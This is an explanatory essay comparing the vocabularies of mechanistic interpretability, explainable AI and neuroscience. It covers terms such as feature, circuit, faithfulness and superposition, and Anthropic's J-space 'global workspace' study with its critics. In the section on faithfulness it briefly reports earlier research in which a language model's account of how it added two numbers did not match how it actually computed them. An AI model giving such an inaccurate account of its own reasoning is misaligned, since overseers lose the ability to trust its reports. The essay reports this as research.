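# Mechanistic interpretability, explainable AI and neuroscience: shared ideas, different words

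## Which research communities are being compared, and where did their vocabularies come from?

Mechanistic interpretability, explainable AI and computational neuroscience all study how networks of simple units represent and process information. Mechanistic interpretability (MI) tries to explain a neural network's behaviour in terms of its internal representations and computations. Explainable AI (XAI) is the broader literature on explaining what models output. Its tools include saliency maps, which score how much each part of an input mattered to the output, and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a named property from a network's internal state. Computational neuroscience builds mathematical models of how brains encode and transform information.

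The fields share a good deal of mathematics, but each developed its own vocabulary. Some words have different meanings in different fields, and a single concept or method may have two or three names. A researcher who doesn't know another field's name for a method can therefore struggle to find out that it exists, or that someone has already shown where it fails.

### One unit, three sets of questions

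Take an image classifier, a network that receives a photograph and outputs a label, and suppose that one of its units becomes strongly active whenever the photograph contains a dog. (A language network might have a unit that does the same for passages about dogs.)

An XAI researcher would usually start from a particular output, such as the network's label "pet" for this photograph. They would ask whether the dog affected the label, which pixels the network relied on, and whether a customer or regulator could follow the explanation. The unit would interest them to the extent that it helps explain the decision.

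An MI researcher would start from the unit itself and ask which earlier units feed it, through which weights, and whether those earlier units detect snouts and fur. The researcher would also ask what later layers do with the unit's output, whether overwriting its value changes the final label, and whether it also responds to something unrelated, such as car bonnets.

A neuroscientist who found a cell in an animal's visual cortex that responds to dogs would want to know how its firing rate changes when the dog shrinks, turns its head or is replaced by a wolf. They would also want to know whether the response depends on what the animal being recorded is doing, and how much information about dogs the neighbouring cells carry, given that any one cell is noisy and the electrodes reach only a few of them.

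Some of the difference in vocabulary probably comes from what each researcher has access to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can observe and intervene on the internal states of an artificial network in ways they cannot with a living brain. An experimenter with electrodes needs words for noise and partial sampling that are much less useful to someone who can rerun a network on the same photograph and record every unit.

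The communities overlap. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, place MI inside XAI, as a set of techniques applied after training and tailored to one kind of model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, also place it there but distinguish it by its audience, since some XAI work produces explanations for non-specialists, whereas MI produces them for people who want a scientific theory of the model. Comparing MI with XAI therefore means comparing one part of XAI with the rest. Much of the rest comes from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), who, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) in *Mechanistic?*, were publishing focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks as early as 2016.

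### Activations, directions and representations

A unit in an artificial network multiplies each number it receives from earlier units by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple non-linear function to the sum (often one that turns negative sums into zero). The result is the unit's activation. In symbols, a unit with weights *w*, constant *b* and non-linear function *f* has the activation *a* = *f*(*w* · *x* + *b*) on incoming numbers *x*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use, whereas the activations change with every input.

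The activations of all the units in a layer form a vector. A layer of three units might produce (0.2, 3.1, 0) on a photograph of a terrier. Each such vector is a point in "activation space", which has one dimension per unit, and so thousands of dimensions in a large language model. A direction in that space specifies a weighted combination of units. The direction (0, 1, 0) picks out the second unit alone, and the terrier scores 3.1 along it. The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) mixes the first two units, and the terrier scores 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 3.1 = 2.6. A dog unit is therefore a dog direction that lies along one axis. A network's directions don't have to line up with its units, and much of MI assumes that they often don't.

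In machine learning, people often use "representation" for any pattern of activations in the middle of a network. Williams and colleagues prefer the stricter sense used by philosophers, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Philosophers also distinguish the vehicle that carries the information (here, the unit or the direction) from the content (dogs).

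If a probe can read "dog" from a layer but no later layer uses that information, the layer has a representation of dogs in the loose sense. Nobody has shown that it has one in the strict sense, because the information has no demonstrated role in what the network does next.

### How interpretability became "mechanistic"

MI's central term, "mechanism", was in use long before anyone applied it to language models. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace it to the philosophy of science, where William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen defined a mechanism as a structure that performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organisation. NLP researchers had used it too. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis, in which "mechanisms" are the algorithms that a network implements internally. They connect that usage to neuroscience through David Marr's levels of analysis,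 which separate what a system computes from the algorithm it runs.

Chris Olah coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the *Circuits* thread, a series of articles that he and other OpenAI researchers published on Distill between March 2020 and April 2021. The opening article aimed to understand neurons in terms of their weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Olah has since confirmed more than once that he wanted a name to distinguish this circuit analysis from saliency maps, which researchers were growing sceptical of.

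That contrast made sense in his part of the field. In 2020 machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency. As a rough measure of the focus on images, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a count showing that more than three times as many papers at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) referred to the main computer vision conference as to any of the main NLP conferences. NLP researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. They mostly worked with probes, the geometry of activation vectors, attention patterns and the analysis of single neurons, and sometimes with causal interventions.

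Several of the *Circuits* researchers then moved to the AI company Anthropic and, in 2021, turned from vision to language. Their first explicit definition of MI compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Much of MI's vocabulary draws on software and electronics, whereas XAI's comes more from statistics and the demands of users, and neuroscience's from physiology. But in language research, the name no longer separated a new kind of method from an old one. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, MI's goals and methods there continued what NLP researchers were already doing. Even the original contrast has disappeared, because MI researchers have since adopted gradient-based attribution, the technique behind many saliency maps.

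### Four meanings of one adjective

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four senses in which people now call interpretability research "mechanistic". Two concern the research and two concern the people.

In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic interpretability research must find causal mechanisms inside the network that explain how it gets from input to output. Induction heads are an example. Given the sequence ABABA, some language models predict B using attention heads, components that carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Certain heads work together to find a previous A and identify what came after it. A study that only correlates a unit's activation with pictures of dogs, or only compares inputs with outputs, doesn't meet this definition.

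Some researchers want an even stricter test, which requires an explanation to trace the whole causal path from input to output. The induction-head explanation would fail this test unless it also covered how the model recognises the repeating pattern and how it turns the retrieved B into a prediction.

The broad technical sense covers any research that describes a model's internals. This adds the correlational study of the dog unit but still excludes the input–output study.

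The narrow cultural sense covers any work that comes out of the MI community. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers by whether their lead authors entered the field through MI or the neighbouring AI alignment community, or have close ties to the NLP conferences. The clearest example of this sense is the treatment of ROME, a 2022 paper known by the name of its method for editing facts in language models. The paper used activation patching, which means replacing an internal activation with its value from another input and measuring the change in the output. In a popular guide to the field published the same year, Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, classed activation patching as MI and credited it to the ROME paper, but put the paper itself outside MI. It is hard to see what technical definition could give that result. Nanda's guide avoided one and described MI as distinct in its culture and research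 taste.

Finally, in the broad cultural sense, "mechanistic interpretability" means all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models, so even the input–output study counts. Saphra and Wiegreffe think NLP researchers adopted the label partly because it had already attracted students, grants and attention.

### What the label covers in 2026

Some researchers still defend the narrow technical sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define MI as producing explanations that are causal-mechanistic, falsifiable, about the model itself, and "ontic", meaning roughly that they refer to things really present in the network. In a long survey, Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, require a mechanistic analysis to engage with the model's internals and to support causal claims by intervening on them. By this standard, a plain probe is not mechanistic, but it can become so once a researcher uses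 the direction it found to change the network's behaviour.

In practice, the survey applies its definition more loosely. It discusses probing at length and calls probes one of the most widely used tools in MI. It also includes in MI's history much work that predates the term, such as Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 demonstration that networks learn distributed representations and a 1991 study by Jeffrey Elman. Elman took a small network that read sentences word by word, found the directions along which its activations varied most, and tracked the activations along them. He examined the network's internals but, as the survey describes the study, did not intervene on them, so the study seems not to meet the second condition. A field's history can include work that does not meet its current definition, but readers of the survey have to work out each time whether "mechanistic interpretability" means work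 that meets the definition or the broader history.

Other recent accounts define MI more broadly. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand, and divide its methods into those that intervene and those that only observe. They note that probing existed long before MI and that researchers now often class it as mechanistic. Williams and colleagues extend the label to earlier work in NLP, computer vision and XAI that also looked for mechanisms.

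The field's workshops have moved the same way. In its call for papers, the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) asked where MI provides value in a fair comparison with linear probing, which treats probing as a competitor from outside the field. A year later, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited any paper that advances our ability to use a network's internal states to understand it. For the 2026 edition, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno define the field in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* as "the study of how neural networks function". Probing fits both of these later descriptions. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes".

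BlackboxNLP, NLP's main interpretability workshop, uses the term MI more narrowly. Its *Call for Papers* (2026) lists MI, described as reverse engineering, as one topic among many. Other topics on the list include testing whether information can be decoded from internal representations and borrowing analysis techniques from neuroscience.

This makes the size of the field hard to measure. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science and found 960 works for "interpretable machine learning" in 2024, but only 23 for "mechanistic interpretability" together with "machine learning". They warn that such searches miss papers whose authors don't use the label, as well as the blogs and forums where much early MI appeared. The 2025 workshop drew more than 600 people, by its organisers' count, so 23 papers is surely far too low.

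### Collisions, duplicates and four relations between ideas

"Mechanistic" is an example of a collision, a word that two communities use for different things. Duplicate terms are different words that communities use for the same thing. For example, NLP researchers often write about a network's "hidden states" where MI researchers write about its "activations", and both mean the same vectors.

Psychologists ran into both problems a century ago when naming mental traits and tests. In 1904 Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, the assumption that two things are alike because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, the assumption that two things differ because their names do. Collisions and duplicates make these mistakes in reasoning more likely, but do little harm among people who know they are there.

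Establishing that two terms are duplicates tells us that the ideas match. It doesn't tell us how the later one came about, and many pairs of ideas match only in part. A later idea can stand to an earlier one in four ways:

- It is the same idea renamed if its authors took it from the earlier work, directly or at second hand, and changed little besides the name.
- It is an independent rediscovery if the content is the same but its authors did not draw on the earlier work.
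- It is an acknowledged extension if its authors start from the earlier work, give it credit and add something of substance. Barez and colleagues describe a case from 2019, in which Fahim Dalvi and colleagues took the existing practice of probing and used the weights inside a trained probe to find the individual neurons that had learned a concept.
- It is a mere analogy if the two share a picture or a motivation and no more. MI's comparison with reverse engineering a compiled program is of this kind. Somebody wrote source code for the program, and nobody wrote any for the network.

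It can be hard to recognise that two methods are similar when their procedures look different. Word2vec, which became popular in 2013, learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. Older methods got their word vectors by factorising large tables of word statistics. In 2014, Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed that word2vec implicitly performs the same general kind of factorisation.

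Judging the history is harder because citations are imperfect evidence. Authors may leave out a source they think everyone knows, or add one after a reviewer points it out. They can also credit the wrong paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the use of activation patching on neural networks to two papers from 2020, two years before the one Nanda credited. Mixed cases are also common, since people who reinvent a method may then improve it.

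The relation between two methods determines how far the known failures of the earlier one apply to the later one. If the later method is the earlier one renamed or rediscovered, every published demonstration that the earlier method fails applies to it unchanged. If it extends the earlier method, it has the failures of whatever it kept, unless the added part removes their cause. If the two are only analogous, a failure in one is only a reason to test for it in the other.

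## Which words do the fields share but use differently?

Words that the fields define differently are most misleading when a sentence still makes sense under the wrong definition. A bank's data scientist, a mechanistic interpretability researcher and a physiologist could each report, "We removed the feature and the prediction didn't change," but each would have done a different experiment. "Feature," "circuit," "attribution," "faithfulness," "selectivity" and "sparse" can all be misread this way.

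### Feature and circuit

In statistics and much of XAI, a feature is an input variable, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table. In MI, it is a property that the network represents internally, usually modelled as a direction in activation space. Neuroscientists mostly use the word for a property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge, whether or not any cell responds to it.

The last two senses can appear in the same paper. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a network's activations as combinations of "feature directions", and elsewhere give "this line has 46 characters" as an example of a feature of a stimulus. No input variable holds the number 46, so the network has to compute it from the text.

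Suppose a lender announces that its model has no feature for ethnicity, meaning that the data has no such column. The network may still infer ethnicity from surnames and postcodes and represent it as a direction, but an MI researcher would take the announcement to mean that no such direction exists. Conversely, an XAI reader who hears that a language model has millions of features may picture millions of input columns, when the input is only a sequence of tokens (words and word fragments).

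In neuroscience, a circuit is a set of anatomically connected neurons. In MI, it is a part of the network's computation, drawn as a graph, that can reproduce some behaviour without the rest. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) uses both senses. It collects three separate responses that Anthropic invited to the paper by its researchers Gurnee and colleagues. The cognitive neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a circuit made of cells with long fibres that reach across the cortex. Nanda, of Google DeepMind, describes a causal graph whose nodes are concepts.

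The wiring of an artificial network is known, but knowing it does little to identify which parts produce a behaviour, because in many layers every unit connects to every unit in the next. MI researchers therefore define a circuit by its effects. They choose some prompts and a measure of performance, then look for a small part of the network that preserves that performance. They might find a different circuit with other prompts, and some methods draw a new diagram for every input. A neuroscientist who reads that somebody has found "the circuit for addition" could easily imagine a fixed piece of wiring. An MI researcher could make the reverse mistake and treat a map of connected cells as evidence that those cells produce a behaviour. Neuroscientists have to record from the cells or silence them to find that out.

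### Attribution and faithfulness

Attribution always means assigning responsibility for an output, but researchers assign it to three kinds of thing. If a chatbot recommended too high a dose of a drug, researchers could use input attribution to look for the words in the question that influenced the answer, such as "adult". They could use training-data attribution to look for the documents the model learned the dose from, such as a forum post with a misplaced decimal point. They could use component attribution to look for the units, attention heads or internal features that produced the recommendation, such as a head that copies numbers from earlier in the text.

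Depending on the answer, the repair might be to reword the question, delete the post and retrain, or alter the head. Even an accurate saliency map won't help a novelist find out whether a model's paragraph derives from her book, because the book isn't in the input.

Attribution to a network's input and attribution to its internal parts use similar mathematics. Gurnee and colleagues group attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching, with other methods that use a network's derivatives at a particular input. They also write of attributions "over tokens or features", where tokens are the input and features are inside the network.

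Faithfulness has two main meanings, and the one used in XAI and NLP is much harder to measure. In those fields, an explanation is faithful if it matches how the model really reached its output. A convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier Anthropic research in which a language model's account of how it had added two numbers bore little relation to how it had actually added them.

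In research on circuits, faithfulness is usually a score. Researchers disable everything outside the proposed circuit and measure how much of the full model's performance survives. If the full model scores *M*, the circuit alone scores *C*, and the model with everything disabled scores *D*, then

faithfulness = (*C* − *D*) / (*M* − *D*).

With scores of 90%, 74% and 10%, the faithfulness is (74 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 80%. It can exceed 100% if the disabled parts were lowering the score.

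This circuit's 80% score measures whether it can do most of the task alone. An XAI reader might conclude that the circuit describes 80% of the model's reasoning, but that may be wrong. The circuit could earn part of its score on questions that the full model gets wrong, while failing on others that the full model gets right. It could also contain a backup route that the model hardly uses until somebody disables the main one. One would need further experiments to find out whether the full model does the task the way the circuit does.

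### Selectivity and sparse

In neuroscience, selectivity refers to a neuron's tuning, or how much more strongly it responds to some stimuli than to others. One common index divides the difference between two responses by their sum. A neuron that fires 40 times a second for dogs and 10 times for cars scores (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6.

In NLP, selectivity can instead be a property of a probe, defined as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on a control task with arbitrary labels. If a probe tells nouns from verbs with 95% accuracy and learns the arbitrary labels with 70% accuracy, its selectivity is 25 percentage points. Researchers subtract the control accuracy because a flexible probe can do well by memorising.

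A neuroscientist who reads that selectivity for part of speech is high in layer 5 would expect units that respond to nouns and hardly at all to verbs. There may be no such units, since a probe adds up evidence across thousands of units and can succeed when each has only a slight preference. Sharply tuned units don't guarantee a selective probe either, because the probe may be flexible enough to learn the arbitrary labels too. Gurnee and colleagues use the word in another sense, calling a set of representations selective when only a small part of the network's processing passes through it.

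"Sparse" can describe activity (few units are active at once), connections (each unit has few inputs) or weights (few are non-zero). A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million possible weights. If each unit receives only 10 inputs, 10,000 weights (1%) are non-zero. The same number would be non-zero if ten units received all 1,000 inputs and the other 990 received none, so a network can have sparse weights without sparse connections. Neither the number of non-zero weights nor the number of inputs per unit determines how many units are active for a given photograph. Even a layer that uses all its million weights can have only 20 active units if each unit needs a lot of input to respond.

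MI researchers usually use "sparse" to describe activity, but often the activity of directions rather than units. In the Anthropic paper, a sparse description of an activation vector combines at most about 25 directions from a set that has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Every unit can contribute to every direction, so the vector may contain no zeros. An engineer who read "sparse code" might expect a smaller file, and a physiologist would expect mostly silent cells but could record from the whole layer without finding one.

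### One sentence, three readings

These ambiguities multiply when the words are used together. Suppose a network reads hospital records and predicts whether a patient will be readmitted, and someone says of a rare lung disease that "this sparse feature has high attribution".

An XAI researcher would probably take the feature to be the column that records the diagnosis. It is sparse in the sense common in data analysis, because it is zero for nearly every patient. It has high attribution if it strongly affects the prediction for patients who have the diagnosis. The researcher can test this by setting the column to zero for those patients and measuring how far the predictions move.

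An MI researcher would take the feature to be a direction inside the network that is active on few records and contributes a lot to the output. To test this, the researcher would count how often the direction is active over many records, then erase it on the records where it is active. Erasing it means replacing the activation vector *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, where *v* is the direction scaled to length one. The predictions should change much more than when the researcher erases a random component of the same size.

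To a neuroscientist, the feature would be the disease itself, a property of the patients. It is sparse if few units respond to it, and it has high attribution if those units account for its effect on the prediction. To test both, the researcher would compare records that differ only in the disease and its consequences, count the units whose activations change, silence those units, and check whether the network still distinguishes the two sets of records.

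All three researchers could do their experiments well and still disagree. Suppose the patients' drugs indicate who has the disease. Zeroing the column would then do almost nothing, while erasing the direction could change the predictions a great deal. If the direction is spread thinly over thousands of units, the neuroscientist's version of the claim is also false. The same sentence about the same network would then be true in MI and false in the other two fields.

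### "Global workspace": a recent borrowing

The fields gradually came to use the six words above differently. By contrast, MI researchers deliberately borrowed "global workspace" from neuroscience in July 2026, and credited the source.

Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace in 1988 as a theory of consciousness. In his account, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them, so the person can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. Dehaene, Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux developed a neuronal version, in which the workspace is a network of cells with long-range connections, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Their version predicts that about a quarter of a second after a stimulus appears, the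 resulting activity either surges into a sustained, widespread state, called "ignition", or dies away.

The theory concerns what philosophers call access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning, action and report. In 1995, Ned Block distinguished this from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience. Some researchers, including Naccache, think that an account of access leaves nothing further to explain.

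Gurnee and colleagues began with report. They wanted to find the representations that a language model is in a position to put into words. At each token, such a model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to this vector at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would change the final layer's vector at the same position and at every later position *t′*. They then averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

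*J*<sub>*ℓ*</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final, *t′*</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*ℓ*, *t*</sub>, for *t′* ≥ *t*.

Combining this matrix with the one the model uses to choose its output gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Extra activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "spider" now or later. The averaging separates this general tendency from effects specific to a single prompt. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and the activations that are combinations of a few of these directions the "J-space".

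They then tested whether the J-space has five properties that the theory associates with conscious access, mostly in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- **Report.** The model had to think of a sport and name it. Swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one changed its answer to rugby. The researchers also split the model's vectors for whole concepts into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The inside part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, against 5% for the remainder.
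- **Control.** Told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had "orange" in its J-space. Instructions to ignore something also brought it in, though less often.
- **Reasoning.** Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model had "spider" in its middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.
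- **Flexible use.** One swap of France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. This was less reliable in general. It worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.
- **Selectivity.** After reading a Spanish passage with "Spanish" swapped for "French", the model said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. Asked to continue the passage, it went on in Spanish.

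The comparison with the remainder is the best part of this evidence. A method that looks for directions connected with speech will find some, but this didn't guarantee that the other 93% of a concept's variance would have so little effect on report, or that the same directions would carry unspoken steps in reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each token over a range of layers. Scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification barely fell, but scores on two-step reasoning, translation and sonnet writing fell well below those of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its working, so Anthropic's summary for general readers overstates the result in reporting that without the J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Scores on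 TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, also fell below the smaller model's, although the summary lists recalling simple facts as something that doesn't need the J-space. This may be because some TriviaQA questions take more than simple recall.

### What carries over from the brain, and what critics dispute

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the five functional properties carry over to their model, along with some structural ones. The J-space has meaningful contents only from about a third of the way through the network. It holds about 25 active directions at a time, accounts for at most a tenth of the variance in activations, and connects to later components more broadly than other directions do. They don't claim to have found separate specialised processors, and their model has no recurrent loops within a single pass through its layers. They take no position on phenomenal consciousness.

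So the functional part of the borrowing is an acknowledged extension of the theory to a new kind of system, but the anatomical part is only an analogy. A neuroscientist who assumes that a "global workspace" includes modules, recurrence and ignition will expect too much of the J-space. An MI researcher who knows the term only from this paper may think it means a set of directions that many components read, and miss the original theory's other requirements.

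Dehaene and Naccache call the result a landmark. Because it supports their own theory, the differences they list carry more weight. The brain's workspace keeps itself active through recurrent loops, and they expect it to rely on dedicated cells. Human working memory holds three or four items, far fewer than the 25 directions reported, although later analyses by the Anthropic team suggest that these directions amount to only about six coherent ideas. They also write that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

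The Anthropic team added an experiment on that point, feeding the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers the activations followed the blend smoothly, but from about 38% of the way through the model they jumped to one country or the other. This resembles ignition, except that the jump happens between layers and is not a surge that sustains itself over time.

The second response comes from Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some representations are available for report and reasoning while most are not, and they consider the evidence for it strong. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. They see signs of this but are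 not convinced. The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the full sense of the theory, which would also require specialised modules that it broadcasts to.

Their main worry about unity comes from how the Jacobian lens picks out directions. The lens selects them by their effect on the model's later output, so we would expect them to have wide effects inside the model too. Those effects could come about by many unrelated routes, with some serving arithmetic, for example, and others creative writing.

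Nanda has no strong opinion on whether the workspace analogy holds, but he is convinced that the model has some kind of working memory for intermediate results. He tried to reproduce the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, the tests of control had moderate success, and the multilingual results held up. The poetry and arithmetic results did not, which he thinks could be due to errors in the replication or to a less capable model. On two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. That fits a simpler explanation, in which "France" and "Paris" share a direction and the model takes no second step. This question is still open for Qwen, but there is evidence against the simpler explanation for Claude, because swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network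 than swapping the answer.

The most hostile reaction is The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (2026), which calls the J-space an "unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness". It also argues that experiments on language models are very hard to control and that the paper seems unlikely ever to be peer reviewed. The point about review is fair, since Anthropic chose the commentators itself. But the functional claims are falsifiable, since some failed when Nanda tested them on another model. The charge of unfalsifiability is a stronger objection to treating the J-space as a measure of experience. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't treat it that way, but they took their term from a theory of consciousness, and many readers will know the term only from that theory.

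## Are superposition and polysemanticity new names for distributed codes?

In MI, a network has features in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, so their directions must overlap. A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated properties. Long before MI researchers used these terms, neuroscientists and connectionists (who built models of thought out of simple networks) wrote about "distributed" codes, in which many neurons together represent each thing. The newer terms could therefore be new names for the same idea.

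Superposition and polysemanticity are closer to subdivisions of distributed coding than to new names for it. "Distributed" covers several arrangements that behave quite differently. Superposition is one of them, and polysemanticity is an effect that more than one of them can produce.

### Thorpe's four codes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used coloured shapes to illustrate the range from local to distributed codes, and Olah (2023) reinterpreted his examples in *Distributed Representations*. Suppose a group of on–off neurons has to represent 16 objects, one for each combination of four shapes and four colours.

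- A **local** code has 16 neurons, one per object. A red triangle turns on the red-triangle neuron and nothing else.
- A **semi-local** code has eight neurons, four for colours and four for shapes. A red triangle turns on two of them.
- A **highly distributed** code has only four neurons, because four on–off neurons have 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 patterns. A red triangle might be 1011, and no single neuron stands for anything.
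- A **semi-distributed** code still treats colour and shape separately, but the colours share neurons with each other and so do the shapes. Neurons A and B together might mean green, and D and E together might mean square.

Olah thinks that such codes differ in two separate ways, whereas neuroscientists have traditionally placed them on one scale. The semi-local code saves neurons by composition: it represents independent properties and combines them. The highly distributed code saves neurons by superposition. It again treats each coloured shape as a single item, but represents more items than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) drew much the same distinction a year earlier.

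The two strategies have different weaknesses. In the semi-local code, a red circle and a blue square shown together activate the same four neurons as a blue circle and a red square, which neuroscientists call the binding problem. The highly distributed code does worse with two objects, because their combined pattern may be the one for a third object. A later neuron also generally can't use a weighted sum of this code's neurons to pick out everything red. The local code avoids these problems, and a later neuron could even respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles.

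Composition and superposition also trade off, because both use the same limited set of patterns. A group of *m* on–off neurons has 2<sup>*m*</sup> patterns. If *n* features can occur in any combination, they need 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns, so *n* can't be larger than *m*. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent 2<sup>*m*</sup> features. Real features probably fall in between. If at most two of 20 features occur together, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 combinations. Eight neurons have 256 patterns, so they are enough, although reading the features back might take a complicated rule.

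This makes it risky to credit "distributed representations" in general, as people sometimes do, with both generalising well and storing more features than there are neurons. Olah associates the first benefit with composition and the second with superposition, and a code can only have more of one by giving up some of the other. He doesn't claim to be the first to see this, and asks readers for earlier work he may have missed.

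### What "superposition" meant before MI

The word itself is at least thirty years older than its use in MI. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, quote a definition that the connectionist Paul Smolensky gave in 1990. A representation Ψ is superpositional if it represents several propositions together by the sum of their separate representations:

Ψ(*p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>) = Ψ(*p*<sub>1</sub>) + Ψ(*p*<sub>2</sub>).

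Klindt and colleagues checked this on a modern vision network. They gave it one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both, and found that the first two activation vectors added up to roughly the third. The effect was statistically significant over ten such examples in the network's activations, but not in the raw pixels.

Smolensky's definition of superposition puts no condition on the number of propositions. If the elephant is (1, 0), the ball is (0, 1) and the two together are (1, 1), the code satisfies his definition, but an MI researcher would say it has no superposition, since each feature has its own dimension. Smolensky's superposition only requires adding representations together, while MI's also requires more features than dimensions. The word therefore has two meanings, though MI's superposition may still be a new name for an older idea.

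A tradition that grew out of connectionism comes closer to the MI sense. According to *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* (2025), "computing in superposition" has five names, including hyperdimensional computing and vector symbolic architectures, and the choice depends mainly on the audience. These systems give each symbol a long random vector and represent a set of symbols as the sum of their vectors. To test whether a symbol is in the set, one measures how similar its vector is to the sum. The procedure is lossy, and *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) calculated its accuracy. That study also trained a network to optimise the superposed representation, but the result was no better than the existing designs.

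This is already most of the MI picture, with overlapping directions, errors and a readout that has to handle them. The main difference is that someone who builds a vector symbolic system chooses its vectors, while an MI researcher gets a trained network and has to work out what its directions are, or whether it has any.

The older literature also has a name for the binding problem in sums of this kind, the "superposition catastrophe". *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (2021) lists it among the standard challenges for connectionist representations. Elhage and colleagues mention binding but leave it out of their theory, treating a red triangle next to a blue square as four features that happen to occur together.

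Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied the idea to language in work that first appeared in 2016. Many models give a word a single vector even if it has several meanings. Arora's group proposed that this vector is a superposition of vectors for the separate meanings. They also proposed a larger set of "discourse atoms", a few of which combine to form any given word's vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "tie", whose most important atoms lie near words for clothing and words for competition records.

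Elhage and colleagues describe Arora's work as the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. But both the word and the idea of adding representations appeared about 25 years earlier. The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the search for many hidden directions in vectors that a model has learned from data.

### Two features in one dimension

The usual MI model of superposition is short enough to write on one line. Let *f* be a list of *d* feature values, most of which are zero on any given input, and let *h* be the activation vector of a layer with *m* units, where *m* is smaller than *d*. Then

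*h* = *Wf* = *f*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*d*</sub>*w*<sub>*d*</sub>.

Each column *w*<sub>*i*</sub> of the matrix *W* is the direction for one feature. More than *m* directions can't all be at right angles to each other in *m* dimensions, so some of them overlap. Reading along one direction then also picks up part of whatever is active along the directions that overlap with it. MI researchers call this interference.

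In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Each feature is independently 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and the single unit holds *h* = *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub>. A readout can estimate *f*<sub>1</sub> as ReLU(*h*) and *f*<sub>2</sub> as ReLU(−*h*), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

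| *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> | Probability | *h* | ReLU readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) |

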